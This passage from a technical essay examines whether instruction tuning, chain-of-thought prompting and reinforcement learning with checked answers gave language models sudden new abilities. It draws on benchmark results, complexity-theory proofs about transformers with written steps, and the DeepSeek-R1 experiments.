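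OpenAI trained ChatGPT specifically for dialogue, which may have improved its conversation in ways that MMLU, a multiple-choice test, would miss. But price and ease of use are enough to explain much of the difference in popularity between a service for programmers and one for everybody. Using ChatGPT's popularity to date the arrival of instruction following puts it almost two years too late.

### How close this comes to a single unlock

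Instruction tuning looks most like an unlock in how well it generalizes. InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, though its tuning data was over 96% English and contained little code. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 produced more story ideas. When asked in Swedish, however, InstructGPT wrote most of the story in English. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) compares this flexibility with people's ability to do a new task as soon as somebody explains it.

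Instruction following comes close to having one cause, because it improves when researchers change only the tuning. But a good prompt has much of the same effect, and so does tuning on responses alone. All three methods start from a base model that already connects requests with answers, and building that model took a large pre-training run.

The gain was sudden for users and, by the raters' judgments, very large for the resources it took. In research it was more gradual, from GPT-2's response to "TL;DR:" through prompted GPT-3 to FLAN and T0. It was also partly expected, since OpenAI had been working on human feedback for several years. ChatGPT's popularity would have been much harder to predict from any test score.

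It is still unclear where pre-trained models learned to connect requests with answers. Sanh and colleagues suspect that much of this ability came from web pages that already pair the two, such as lists of trivia questions with their answers. More recent base models were probably also trained on chatbot transcripts, which would make them seem to have learned to follow instructions without being taught.

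Researchers could test this by pre-training two models on the same amount of text, with question-and-answer pages, written exercises and chatbot transcripts removed from one model's text. They would then tune both on 10, 100, 1,000 and more examples, and spend as much effort on finding good prompts as on tuning. If the model trained without those pages needed only a few more examples than the other, instruction following would be a by-product of learning language in general. If it needed hundreds of thousands, pre-training on ordinary web text, which includes such pages, would already be teaching models much of what they need to follow instructions.

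## When writing out steps helps, from scratchpads to prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting changes only the prompt, while instruction tuning slightly changes the model's parameters, so the effect of chain-of-thought is easier to isolate. It is hard to say when the technique began, though, because people had been getting models to write out intermediate steps for years before the idea became famous in 2022.

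### Players, worked solutions and scratchpads

Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* dates the discovery to July 2020. Early GPT-3 users playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on the model, found that it failed at most multiplication but could get the answer if they had a fictional character work through the problem in a dialogue. In *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, an early user describes getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by having one copy of the model pick out the next number and another keep a running total.

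These were anecdotes without scores. A commenter on that post warned that such demonstrations look most impressive when readers can't see how much of the work the person is doing. Another commenter tried similar prompts and got much worse results.

The idea is older still. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) credits Ling and colleagues with pioneering written explanations for maths problems in 2017. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues created GSM8K, a larger collection of school maths problems with worked solutions, and used it to tune an existing language model.

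In *Show Your Work*, from late 2021, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained models to use a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, before writing the answer, 86. They reasoned that a transformer does a limited amount of computation before each token, so a hard problem needs more tokens. They tuned models with up to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add, while models without one failed at every size. On sums of nine or ten digits, longer than any in the training data, only models with a scratchpad had any success.

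Scratchpads didn't always help. A 137-billion-parameter model tuned to write out each step predicted the results of simple artificial Python programs 41.5% of the time, compared with 20% for a version that didn't write out the steps. On programs written by people, with only 374 problems to train on, the version with steps got 5% right and the version without got 10%.

### Worked examples in the prompt

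Wei and colleagues replaced this training with a prompt. They wrote out the reasoning for eight maths problems and put these examples before each new question. The largest PaLM model solved 17.9% of GSM8K when the examples gave only the answers, and 56.9% when they included the reasoning. The gain was largest on problems that needed several steps. On a set of one-step problems, the largest GPT-3 model's score fell slightly with a chain of thought, from 90.9% to 88.8%.

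The researchers also tested why the steps helped. When the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, it did about as well as with no steps, so extra tokens alone were not enough. Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, which counts against the idea that the examples just reminded the model of relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation helped on easy problems but hardly at all on GSM8K, where turning the word problem into an equation is much of the difficulty.

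The method also worked outside arithmetic. PaLM was 95.4% accurate at judging whether sentences about sport were plausible, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. But the gain on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, was minimal.

### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then removed the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, and asked for the answer in a second prompt. Most of their tests used text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned GPT-3. Its score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The largest PaLM model showed similar gains. Eight examples without reasoning raised the MultiArith score only to 33.8%, while eight with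 reasoning raised it to 93.0%.

Several phrasings gave similar scores on MultiArith. "First," scored 77.3%, "Let's think about this logically" 74.5%, and "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" 72.2%, while "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%. Reynolds and McDonell had suggested the "splitting it into steps" prompt in 2021 but had not measured its effect across tasks.

One of the apparent gains came from how the researchers worded the request for an answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the score rose from 12.7% to 54.8% when the model wrote out steps. But the model scored 54.3% without steps when the prompt ended in "The answer is". On CommonsenseQA, writing out steps lowered the score. The gains on MultiArith and GSM8K were nearly the same with either prompt ending.

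### Another size threshold that moved

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than with no steps. These are some of their scores on GSM8K:

| Model | Parameters | Answer only (%) | With steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
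| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The table doesn't support a threshold at 100 billion parameters. Writing out steps tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which gained far more than a LaMDA model over twice its size. The jump between the two GPT-3 models is also partly misleading because the larger one had different tuning data, as Kojima and colleagues note.

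Gwern suggests that small models gain so little from writing out steps because an error in any step makes the answer wrong, and small models make many errors per step. If so, the benefit can rise steeply even though accuracy per step improves gradually, much as exact-match scoring exaggerated the jump in GPT-3's addition.

Training can make written steps useful in much smaller models. Nye and colleagues had already taught models of 1 billion parameters or fewer to add by writing out the steps. Liu and colleagues' *TinyGSM* (2023) reports more than 80% on GSM8K with small models, well above PaLM's 56.9%. As with instruction tuning, the model size at which the benefit appeared depended on the method.

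Decoding, the procedure for choosing each token from the model's probabilities, matters too. Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. If the most probable first token begins a bare answer and the second most probable begins a worked solution, greedy decoding never produces the worked solution, even though the model gives it a fair probability. Trying several first tokens could bring out a chain of thought without a prompt asking for one, even in a fairly small model. Karan and Du (2025) make a related claim in the title of their paper, *Reasoning With Sampling: Your Base Model Is Smarter Than You Think*, which is listed in Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*.

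### Mostly mathematics and logic

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that a chain of thought helps mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic. Many researchers had assumed by then that it improves almost any kind of reasoning. The study covered 1,218 comparisons, from 110 papers, between answering with and without steps. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

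Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Writing out steps raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, but made little or no difference on commonsense or reading comprehension questions. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Writing out steps helped mostly with carrying it out, which an ordinary program did better. Models did best when they translated a problem into formal terms and handed it to a solver. The survey may even overstate the benefit of chains of thought, since they use more computation than direct answers. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount, for example by letting the model answer directly several times.

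The survey covers models up to 2024, most of which wrote out steps because a prompt or ordinary tuning encouraged it. Its positive finding probably still holds in 2026, because written steps still help most on exact problems with many steps. Even the strongest models seem limited without them. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists a 2026 estimate by Woodruff and colleagues that frontier models without a chain of thought have an even chance of solving three-minute problems.

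The finding that steps add almost nothing elsewhere is less secure for newer models, because prompting experiments can't show what further training adds to reasoning models. Reasoning models clearly beat base models on puzzles such as ARC-AGI-1, but these puzzles have exact rules and are arguably symbolic too, so they don't settle whether steps help elsewhere. More steps are not always better. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) describes a way to train reasoning models to stop once they have written enough to support an answer.

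Comparing a model's performance with and without written steps may also become harder. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report saying that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequential thinking. Such a model might take many hidden steps before giving an answer that shows none.

### Joining facts that never appear together

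It is puzzling that writing out steps helps, since the steps add no new information from the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trace the benefit to the training data, where each document usually covers a few closely related things. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but the page on France is unlikely to describe the climate of Paris. A model asked about the climate of France's capital should do better if it first writes "Paris".

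Suppose guidebooks mention whether a village is on the north coast (A) and whether it has herring boats (B), while trade directories mention herring boats and smokehouses (C). No text mentions both the coast and smokehouses. Of the villages on the north coast, 90% have boats. A smokehouse exists in 80% of villages with boats and 10% of those without. If the coast tells us nothing more about smokehouses once we know about the boats, then

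P(C | A) = P(C | B) × P(B | A) + P(C | not B) × P(not B | A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

A model that answers at once has no training examples of A with C to draw on. Prystawski and colleagues found that such models tend to give the overall frequency of C. If half of all villages are on the north coast, and 20% of the others have boats, then 48.5% of all villages have smokehouses, well short of the correct 73% for a village on the north coast. A model that writes down B first needs only the two links it has learned, from A to B and from B to C. Nine times out of ten it writes that the north coast village has boats, and then gives a smokehouse a probability of 80%. The other time it writes that the village has no boats, and gives 10%. The average over many attempts is 73%.

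Prystawski and colleagues proved that steps reduce this kind of error in a simplified model trained only on neighbouring pairs in a chain of variables. They then trained small transformers on artificial data from networks of 100 linked yes-or-no variables, and tested them on pairs that had never appeared together. Steps helped when each training sample covered a small neighbourhood of linked variables, but made no substantial difference when each sample included nearly all the variables, or when the variables that appeared together had little influence on one another. Irrelevant steps didn't help, but steps the model selected worked about as well as ideal ones.

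Writing out steps reduced the amount of training needed, as well as making up for missing data. A model that answered directly needed more than three times as much training to match the first model's accuracy with steps, even though it was trained on every variable, including the tested pairs.

This account may explain why writing out steps helps so much in mathematics. Web text contains "4 × 6 = 24" many times, but a new word problem has probably never appeared beside its answer. The account fits less well with Sprague and colleagues' finding of no overall gain on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require linking several facts. Perhaps large models are trained on so much text that many of the useful pairs already appear together in it, or perhaps they can make a short link without writing it down. Prystawski and colleagues studied small models and simple variables, so we can't tell from their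 experiments which explanation is right.

### Judging the prompting case

In terms of cause, prompting comes closest to a single unlock, because researchers could quadruple a model's score by changing a few words in the prompt without changing the model. But the new words worked only because pre-training had already taught the model to produce fairly reliable steps, and much smaller models could learn to use steps through training.

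Anyone who tried the new prompt on an existing model saw a sudden gain. Kojima and colleagues found that it also worked on the original GPT-3, so some of the benefit had been available since 2020. The best GSM8K score of any system rose much less, from 55% for a tuned GPT-3 with a second model checking its answers to 56.9% for PaLM. The clumsy early attempts and the growing benefit with model size both fit a gradualist account.

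One phrase worked on many different problems, but most of them were mathematical or symbolic. Gwern says that nobody predicted the effect before users found it. Researchers knew by 2017 that written steps could help a model trained to produce them. The surprise was that a large model could do this without such training.

To settle how much was new, researchers could pre-train models of several sizes on text with and without worked solutions, then test each model with no steps, with prompted steps, and with several direct answers that together use as much computation as the steps. If models that had never read a worked solution still gained a great deal from "Let's think step by step", the prompt would be drawing on something much more general than a familiar style of writing. The training text should also include pairs of invented facts, only some of which appear together. If Prystawski and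 colleagues are right, steps should help most with the pairs that never appeared together, whether or not the question involves mathematics.

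## What writing out steps adds to a transformer's computing power

Prompting experiments show that written steps help, mostly in mathematics and logic, but not whether the model needed them. A better-trained model might do the same work and give only the answer. Complexity theory, which studies how much work a problem requires, partly answers this question and provides the strongest theoretical case that language models crossed a threshold. If one widely believed but unproved conjecture is true, a transformer that answers at once can't solve some problems at every input length, however well it is trained, but a small transformer that writes out steps can.

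### A fixed number of layers

A transformer produces each token in one pass through its layers. At each token, a layer can use only what the layer below calculated for that token and earlier ones. The full-size GPT-2 has 48 layers, so one pass can do at most 48 rounds of calculation in sequence. A longer prompt adds calculations to each round but doesn't add rounds. Each token the model writes becomes input to another pass through all 48 layers, so after 100 written tokens, the answer can depend on about 4,800 rounds in sequence.

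Researchers describe this limit by comparing transformers with circuits of simple gates, each of which outputs 0 or 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and its size is the total number of gates.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. Each gate can read any number of inputs and computes *and*, *or*, *not* or *majority* (whether more than half its inputs are 1). The number of gates may grow only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the input length). Multiplying two long numbers is in TC0. In NC1, each gate reads at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of layers. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

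Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and every problem in NC1 is in P. Most researchers believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved even that TC0 is smaller than P (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). Their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, also gives the basic limit on transformers. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers without writing out steps and stores each number with a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length, about 20 bits for a million tokens. The proof replaces each transformer layer with a few layers of gates, and it needs majority gates because attention averages over many tokens.

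### Shuffling five objects

The task is to find the order of five objects in a row after *n* instructions to rearrange them. If the row starts as ABCDE, swapping the first two objects gives BACDE, moving the last object to the front then gives EBACD, and reversing the row gives DCABE.

If a model writes down the new order of the five objects after each instruction, each step takes only one table lookup. There are 120 possible orders and 120 possible shufflings, so a table with 14,400 entries covers every case, no matter how many shufflings the model has to follow.

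Answering at once is harder because the order of the instructions matters. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two objects and then reversing the row gives EDCAB, while reversing first gives DECBA. If every instruction were to move the front object to the back, the model could count the moves and take the remainder after dividing by five, but counting is not enough when the shufflings are mixed.

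A circuit can combine neighbouring pairs of shufflings, which is faster than taking them one by one. This turns 1,000 shufflings into 500, then 250, until one is left after ten rounds. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of shufflings, so the problem is in NC1. A TC0 circuit would have to solve it in a fixed number of rounds, however many shufflings there are.

David Barrington proved in 1986 that a very shallow circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into one about shuffling five objects. If TC0 circuits could solve the shuffling problem for any number of shuffles, they could therefore solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines this result with the limit on transformers. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number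 of layers can always tell, without writing out steps, whether *n* shuffles return the objects to their original order, even if the model gets polynomially wider as *n* grows. A transformer can solve the problem if it writes out roughly *n* steps. The argument needs at least five objects, because shallow circuits can handle four.

The theorem is about shuffling problems of all lengths, but twenty rounds of pairing would be enough for a million shufflings. It therefore doesn't rule out a 48-layer model answering any such problem that a person is likely to set.

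### What the main theorems assume

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for school mathematics. They studied arithmetic expressions with brackets, and sets of linear equations with as many unknowns as equations. To avoid fractions and large numbers, they kept only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number. If the prime is 7, for example, 2 + 6 = 1.

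The results assume logarithmic precision and that TC0 and NC1 differ. For any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on how width grows with problem length, there is a length at which every model that answers at once fails on some problems. If the model writes out its working in ordinary mathematical notation, five layers are enough for expressions of any length and four for equations, with five attention heads per layer and a fixed width. However, the theorem allows different parameters for each length.

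Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how much power a given number of steps adds. They compared transformers with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Ignoring constant factors, their results are these:

| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | Steps if *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
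| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| log *n* | 10 | Only problems that need very little working memory |
| *n* | 1,000 | Everything a Turing machine can do in *n* steps, including shuffling, but nothing that takes it much longer than *n*² steps |
| Any fixed power of *n* | 1,000,000 for *n*² | Exactly the problems in P |

They found no specific problem that becomes solvable with only log *n* steps. Their positive results assume a slightly unusual way of rescaling numbers between layers and an idealised kind of attention, in which a head spreads its weight equally over some tokens and ignores the rest. The limits hold without these assumptions. Unlike Feng and colleagues, they use one set of parameters for every input length.

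Li and colleagues also studied models that store each value in a fixed number of bits, as real models do. In a single pass, such a model can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates, so it can't tell whether a long string contains an even number of ones. AC0 is proven to be smaller than TC0, so in this setting written steps add power even if the conjecture about TC0 and NC1 is false. With *T* steps, the model can compute anything a circuit with *T* gates can, because each written token can record the output of one gate.

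Li and colleagues also explain why very short chains add little. Ten steps that each write a 0 or a 1 have only 1,024 possible outcomes, so a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. A thousand steps have 2^1000, which is far too many to check.

### How one proof works

Merrill and Sabharwal's simplest construction applies directly to the shuffling problem. The prompt contains a start marker followed by the shufflings, and the model begins by writing the starting order. Suppose the model has just written the order that results from the first *k* − 1 shufflings.

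1. One attention head finds out which shuffling comes next. It spreads its weight equally over the start marker and the *k* − 1 tokens that the model wrote before the latest one, copying a 1 from the marker and a 0 from the others. The average is 1/*k*.
2. Each shuffling in the prompt has already calculated its own position in the same way, so the *j*th one carries the number 1/*j*.
3. The model turns 1/*k* into an arrow of length one that points in the direction (1/*k*, 1), and does the same with each 1/*j*. Multiplying matching entries of two arrows and adding up gives 1 if *j* = *k* and less than 1 otherwise. Another head puts all its weight on the best match, and so retrieves shuffling *k*.
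4. The layer that processes each token separately looks up the current order and shuffling *k* in the table, and the model writes the new order.

To simulate a Turing machine, the model writes down each change to the machine's memory and uses attention to find the latest change at the location the machine is reading.

This construction would not work in practice. When *k* is 1,000, the score for shuffling 1,001 is only about half a trillionth lower than the score for the right shuffling, a difference much too small to show up in 32-bit numbers. The proof works because it assumes that attention always picks the best match and that precision grows with length. A trained model would have to keep track of positions in some other way.

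### How many steps a problem needs

Researchers have found that some problems need more than a few written steps, although their results depend on how they simplify attention. This makes writing out steps look less like a single unlock.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each head attends to exactly one token. It proves that any problem a finite-state machine can solve needs either no written steps or a number that grows in proportion to the input's length. The shuffling problem and parity (whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones) are two such problems that need the steps. The proof fixes some of the input to draw the attention of every head. If the chain is too short, the rest of the input can't affect the answer. But changing any one bit changes the parity, so a short chain must sometimes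 give the wrong answer.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, limit communication instead. They cut the input in two at any point and let only a fixed number of bits and tokens cross from the earlier part to the later one. Parity is easy under this limit, because one bit can record whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. But majority takes a number of steps proportional to *n*, because the earlier part has to send a count that grows with the input, even though a TC0 circuit solves majority with a single gate. The two simplified models differ on which easy problems need steps, and neither is clearly the right description of a real transformer.

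Both predict that chains must get longer as the input grows on some problems, including deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. Tomlinson and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's token use grew roughly in proportion to input size on majority, the route problem, and matching triplets of numbers. The model did much worse when they gave it fewer tokens.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that, for any ordinary budget of *n* steps or more, raising the budget to a power slightly above 1 lets transformers solve new problems. For example, some problem can be solved with about *n*^1.1 steps but not with any fixed multiple of *n*. The proof doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

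Le and colleagues start from the known result that a transformer can do more with *n*⁹ steps than with *n*. Suppose it could do no more with *n*^1.1 steps than with *n*. Adding blank symbols to a problem makes its input longer, which increases the number of steps allowed. It would then follow that the transformer could do no more with *n*^1.2 steps than with *n*^1.1, and repeating the argument up to *n*⁹ would contradict the known result. So a transformer does not get all of its extra power at any single number of steps.

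### Steps without words

The extra power comes from repeated passes through the network, which a model can make without writing words. A looped transformer sends its output back through the same layers several times before it produces a token, as OpenAI's Astra reportedly does. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that such a model can in theory imitate a chain of thought with hidden "latent thoughts". *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) adds that looping can work on several parts of a problem at once, whereas a chain of thought must take them one after another.

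Looping adds this kind of power only if the number of loops can grow with the problem. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, point out that a fixed number of hidden steps has the same kind of limit as a fixed number of layers. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, don't remove the limit either, because their content doesn't depend on anything the model has calculated and so can't carry results from one pass to the next. Consistent with this, PaLM did about as well with dots as with no written steps.

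### What training finds

A proof that some set of parameters can solve a problem doesn't show that training will find those parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal say their positive results don't show that transformers can learn to use steps well. Proofs of what transformers can't do are more informative, because if no parameters can solve a problem, training can't produce a model that solves it.

Experiments with small models partly fit the theory. Li and colleagues trained models to track the five objects and say where one of them ended up. Without written steps, accuracy was usually about 20%, no better than guessing among five places. To check whether the models only lacked information, the researchers also trained some of them to predict the intermediate orders, without letting them read their own steps back. These did better than models trained only on the answer, but never as well as models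 that wrote the steps.

He and colleagues used a version with 60 possible outcomes. Researchers have proved that shallow circuits from a slightly weaker class can only guess the outcome on long inputs. Four-layer models trained to write every intermediate order were always right, for up to 128 shufflings. When the team replaced these written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Without a chain, models trained on the correct order at every position could follow about the first 8 shufflings with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. The theory predicts this increase with more layers.

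Other results from the same experiments are hard to explain by a lack of computing power. Models trained to write only some of the intermediate orders did no better than guessing, yet a four-layer model could combine about 30 shufflings in one pass, so it had enough layers to skip a few orders. Another test used a puzzle that combines shufflings of four objects with a counter that runs from 0 to 4. Shallow circuits can solve this puzzle, but without a chain the trained models were right only a quarter of the time on long inputs. They had learned the part that counting can solve and guessed the rest.

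The gap between theory and practice was even wider in larger models. He and colleagues described the 60-outcome problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain, none scored above 3%, even with only four shufflings, though their number of layers should allow them to handle far more. The models did equally badly on a version that needs only counting. With its full chain, the largest model scored 62% on four shufflings and 29% on eight, although a theoretical transformer that writes steps would never make a mistake. If each shuffling had an equal and independent chance of going wrong, accuracy would have fallen only to about 38% on eight.

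Writing out steps can also make a problem easier to learn, and the clearest case is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. Parity is in TC0, and some transformers can in theory solve it without writing out steps, but trained ones consistently fail on long strings. Amiri and colleagues cite Hahn and Rofin's (2024) explanation that, because every bit affects the answer, the parameters that solve parity need very precise values, which training rarely finds. If the model writes down whether the count so far is odd or even, each step depends only on the previous one and the next bit, which is much easier to learn.

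Written steps may therefore help real models mainly by breaking a problem into parts that are easy to learn, long before the limits of a single pass matter. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the scores of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The models clearly relied on what they had written, but nobody knows how many of those problems a transformer could in principle solve in a single pass.

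### Whether the extra power was an unlock

Writing out steps is the closest parallel to Merge in the history of language models. Merge can apply to its own output, and a transformer can read back what it has written. In both cases, repeating one operation removes a fixed limit. Written steps also meet the test for a single cause unusually well, because the theorems compare the same architecture with and without them. The gain is very general too, since a transformer with enough steps can solve every problem in P.

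However, the computing power that written steps add can't explain why they became useful when they did. Any transformer that produced text token by token had this power, and such models had existed since 2017. Li and colleagues describe the architecture in their proofs as very similar to GPT-2's, and even the smallest GPT-2 had 12 layers, more than twice as many as the constructions of Feng and colleagues need. If this power had been enough to unlock reasoning, GPT-2 would have reasoned well in 2019. Instead, written steps became useful with GPT-3 and PaLM, which differed from GPT-2 in scale and training.

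This power wasn't new to neural networks either. A recurrent network updates its memory each time it reads a token, so it can keep track of five objects without writing anything. Transformers dropped this step-by-step processing, which made them much easier to train in parallel. Writing out steps restores it, and transformers can also look back at everything they have written. Feng and colleagues proved that fixed-size recurrent networks can't solve the arithmetic and equation problems from their paper, even by writing out the same steps.

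In practice, more steps also bring gradual gains. The theorems distinguish a fixed number of steps from one that grows without limit, but every real model has a maximum context length. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. A method that needs *n*² steps for an input of *n* tokens would fill that context when the input reached about 500 tokens. The benefit to users depends on how many steps a model can write before it runs out of context or makes a serious mistake, and developers can raise that number gradually, partly through training that makes long chains useful.

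Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that a transformer with unlimited steps and exact arithmetic can simulate any Turing machine. A year later, GPT-3's users got it to multiply by having it write out the working. No one could have predicted from the proof which model would first be able to do this, or what a user would have to type.

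## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

In theory, a transformer that writes out steps can solve far more problems than one that answers immediately, but base models make too many mistakes to benefit much. Reasoning models such as o1 benefit far more. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning ability or only makes it use its existing ability reliably.

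### Learning from checked answers

In RLHF, a second network scores responses by how much people would probably like them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that network with a program that checks whether the answer is right, so it suits mathematics and coding. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described a much-imitated version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the training works like this:

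1. The model writes 16 solutions. It picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the solutions differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on test cases, and gives the solution a reward of 1 or 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded the model for marking off its reasoning from its answer.)
3. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the solution's advantage.
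4. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to make every token in a solution with a positive advantage more probable, and every token in a solution with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A right solution may contain useless steps, and training reinforces those too. But over millions of solutions, helpful steps turn up more often in the right ones, so training favors them without anyone having to show the model how to reason.

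If all 16 solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but one that solves it 0.1% of the time has less than a 2% chance. RLVR therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes, which is one reason to suspect that it can't add much reasoning ability.

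### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying this method to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first tuning it on examples of reasoning. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model learned from about 5.3 million solutions, over 10,400 updates of 512 solutions each. Its solutions grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek never rewarded length.

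Accuracy and solution length both jumped at update 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, so the jump had a known cause outside the model.

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution and was poor at following instructions. To make DeepSeek-R1, the company added more reinforcement learning, ordinary instruction data and thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. The AIME score barely changed, at 79.8%, so nearly all of the gain in mathematics had come from the base model and a program that checked answers. The score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 46.6% to 83.3%.

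DeepSeek's explanation draws on both sides of the dispute. It says that checking and reflection emerged during reinforcement learning, but also that pre-trained models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning. The base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and on some web pages that contained answers by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero was therefore not a clean test of whether rewards alone can teach a model to reason.

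### The "aha moment"

While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. DeepSeek found that the model suddenly began using "wait" much more often, and took this as a sign that the model had developed a new way of reasoning.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, already wrote phrases like "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning, when given 500 problems from MATH. R1-Zero used such phrases more often, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a similar finding by Liu and colleagues, who saw self-reflection at the very start of another training run.

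Later reports haven't settled the argument. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces where "wait" comes from in reasoning models, cites several studies that locate reflection in pre-training. It also cites a claim that self-verification emerged through reinforcement learning in a model with about a trillion parameters, but notes that the claim comes without a figure for how often the base model used reflective words. Without that figure, we can't tell whether reinforcement learning created the behaviour or only made it more common. DeepSeek's sudden increase in "wait" looks real, but the base model could already write the word, and counting one word is a poor way to measure reasoning.

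### Many attempts by the base model

A better test gives the base model more attempts at each problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct.

If a base model solves every problem 5% of the time, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. Suppose that after training, it solves 80% of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises to 72%, but its pass@64 falls to 80%. The base model overtakes the trained one at about 32 attempts per problem. Training has made the model far more useful, but it can no longer solve a fifth of the problems.

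Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models usually caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

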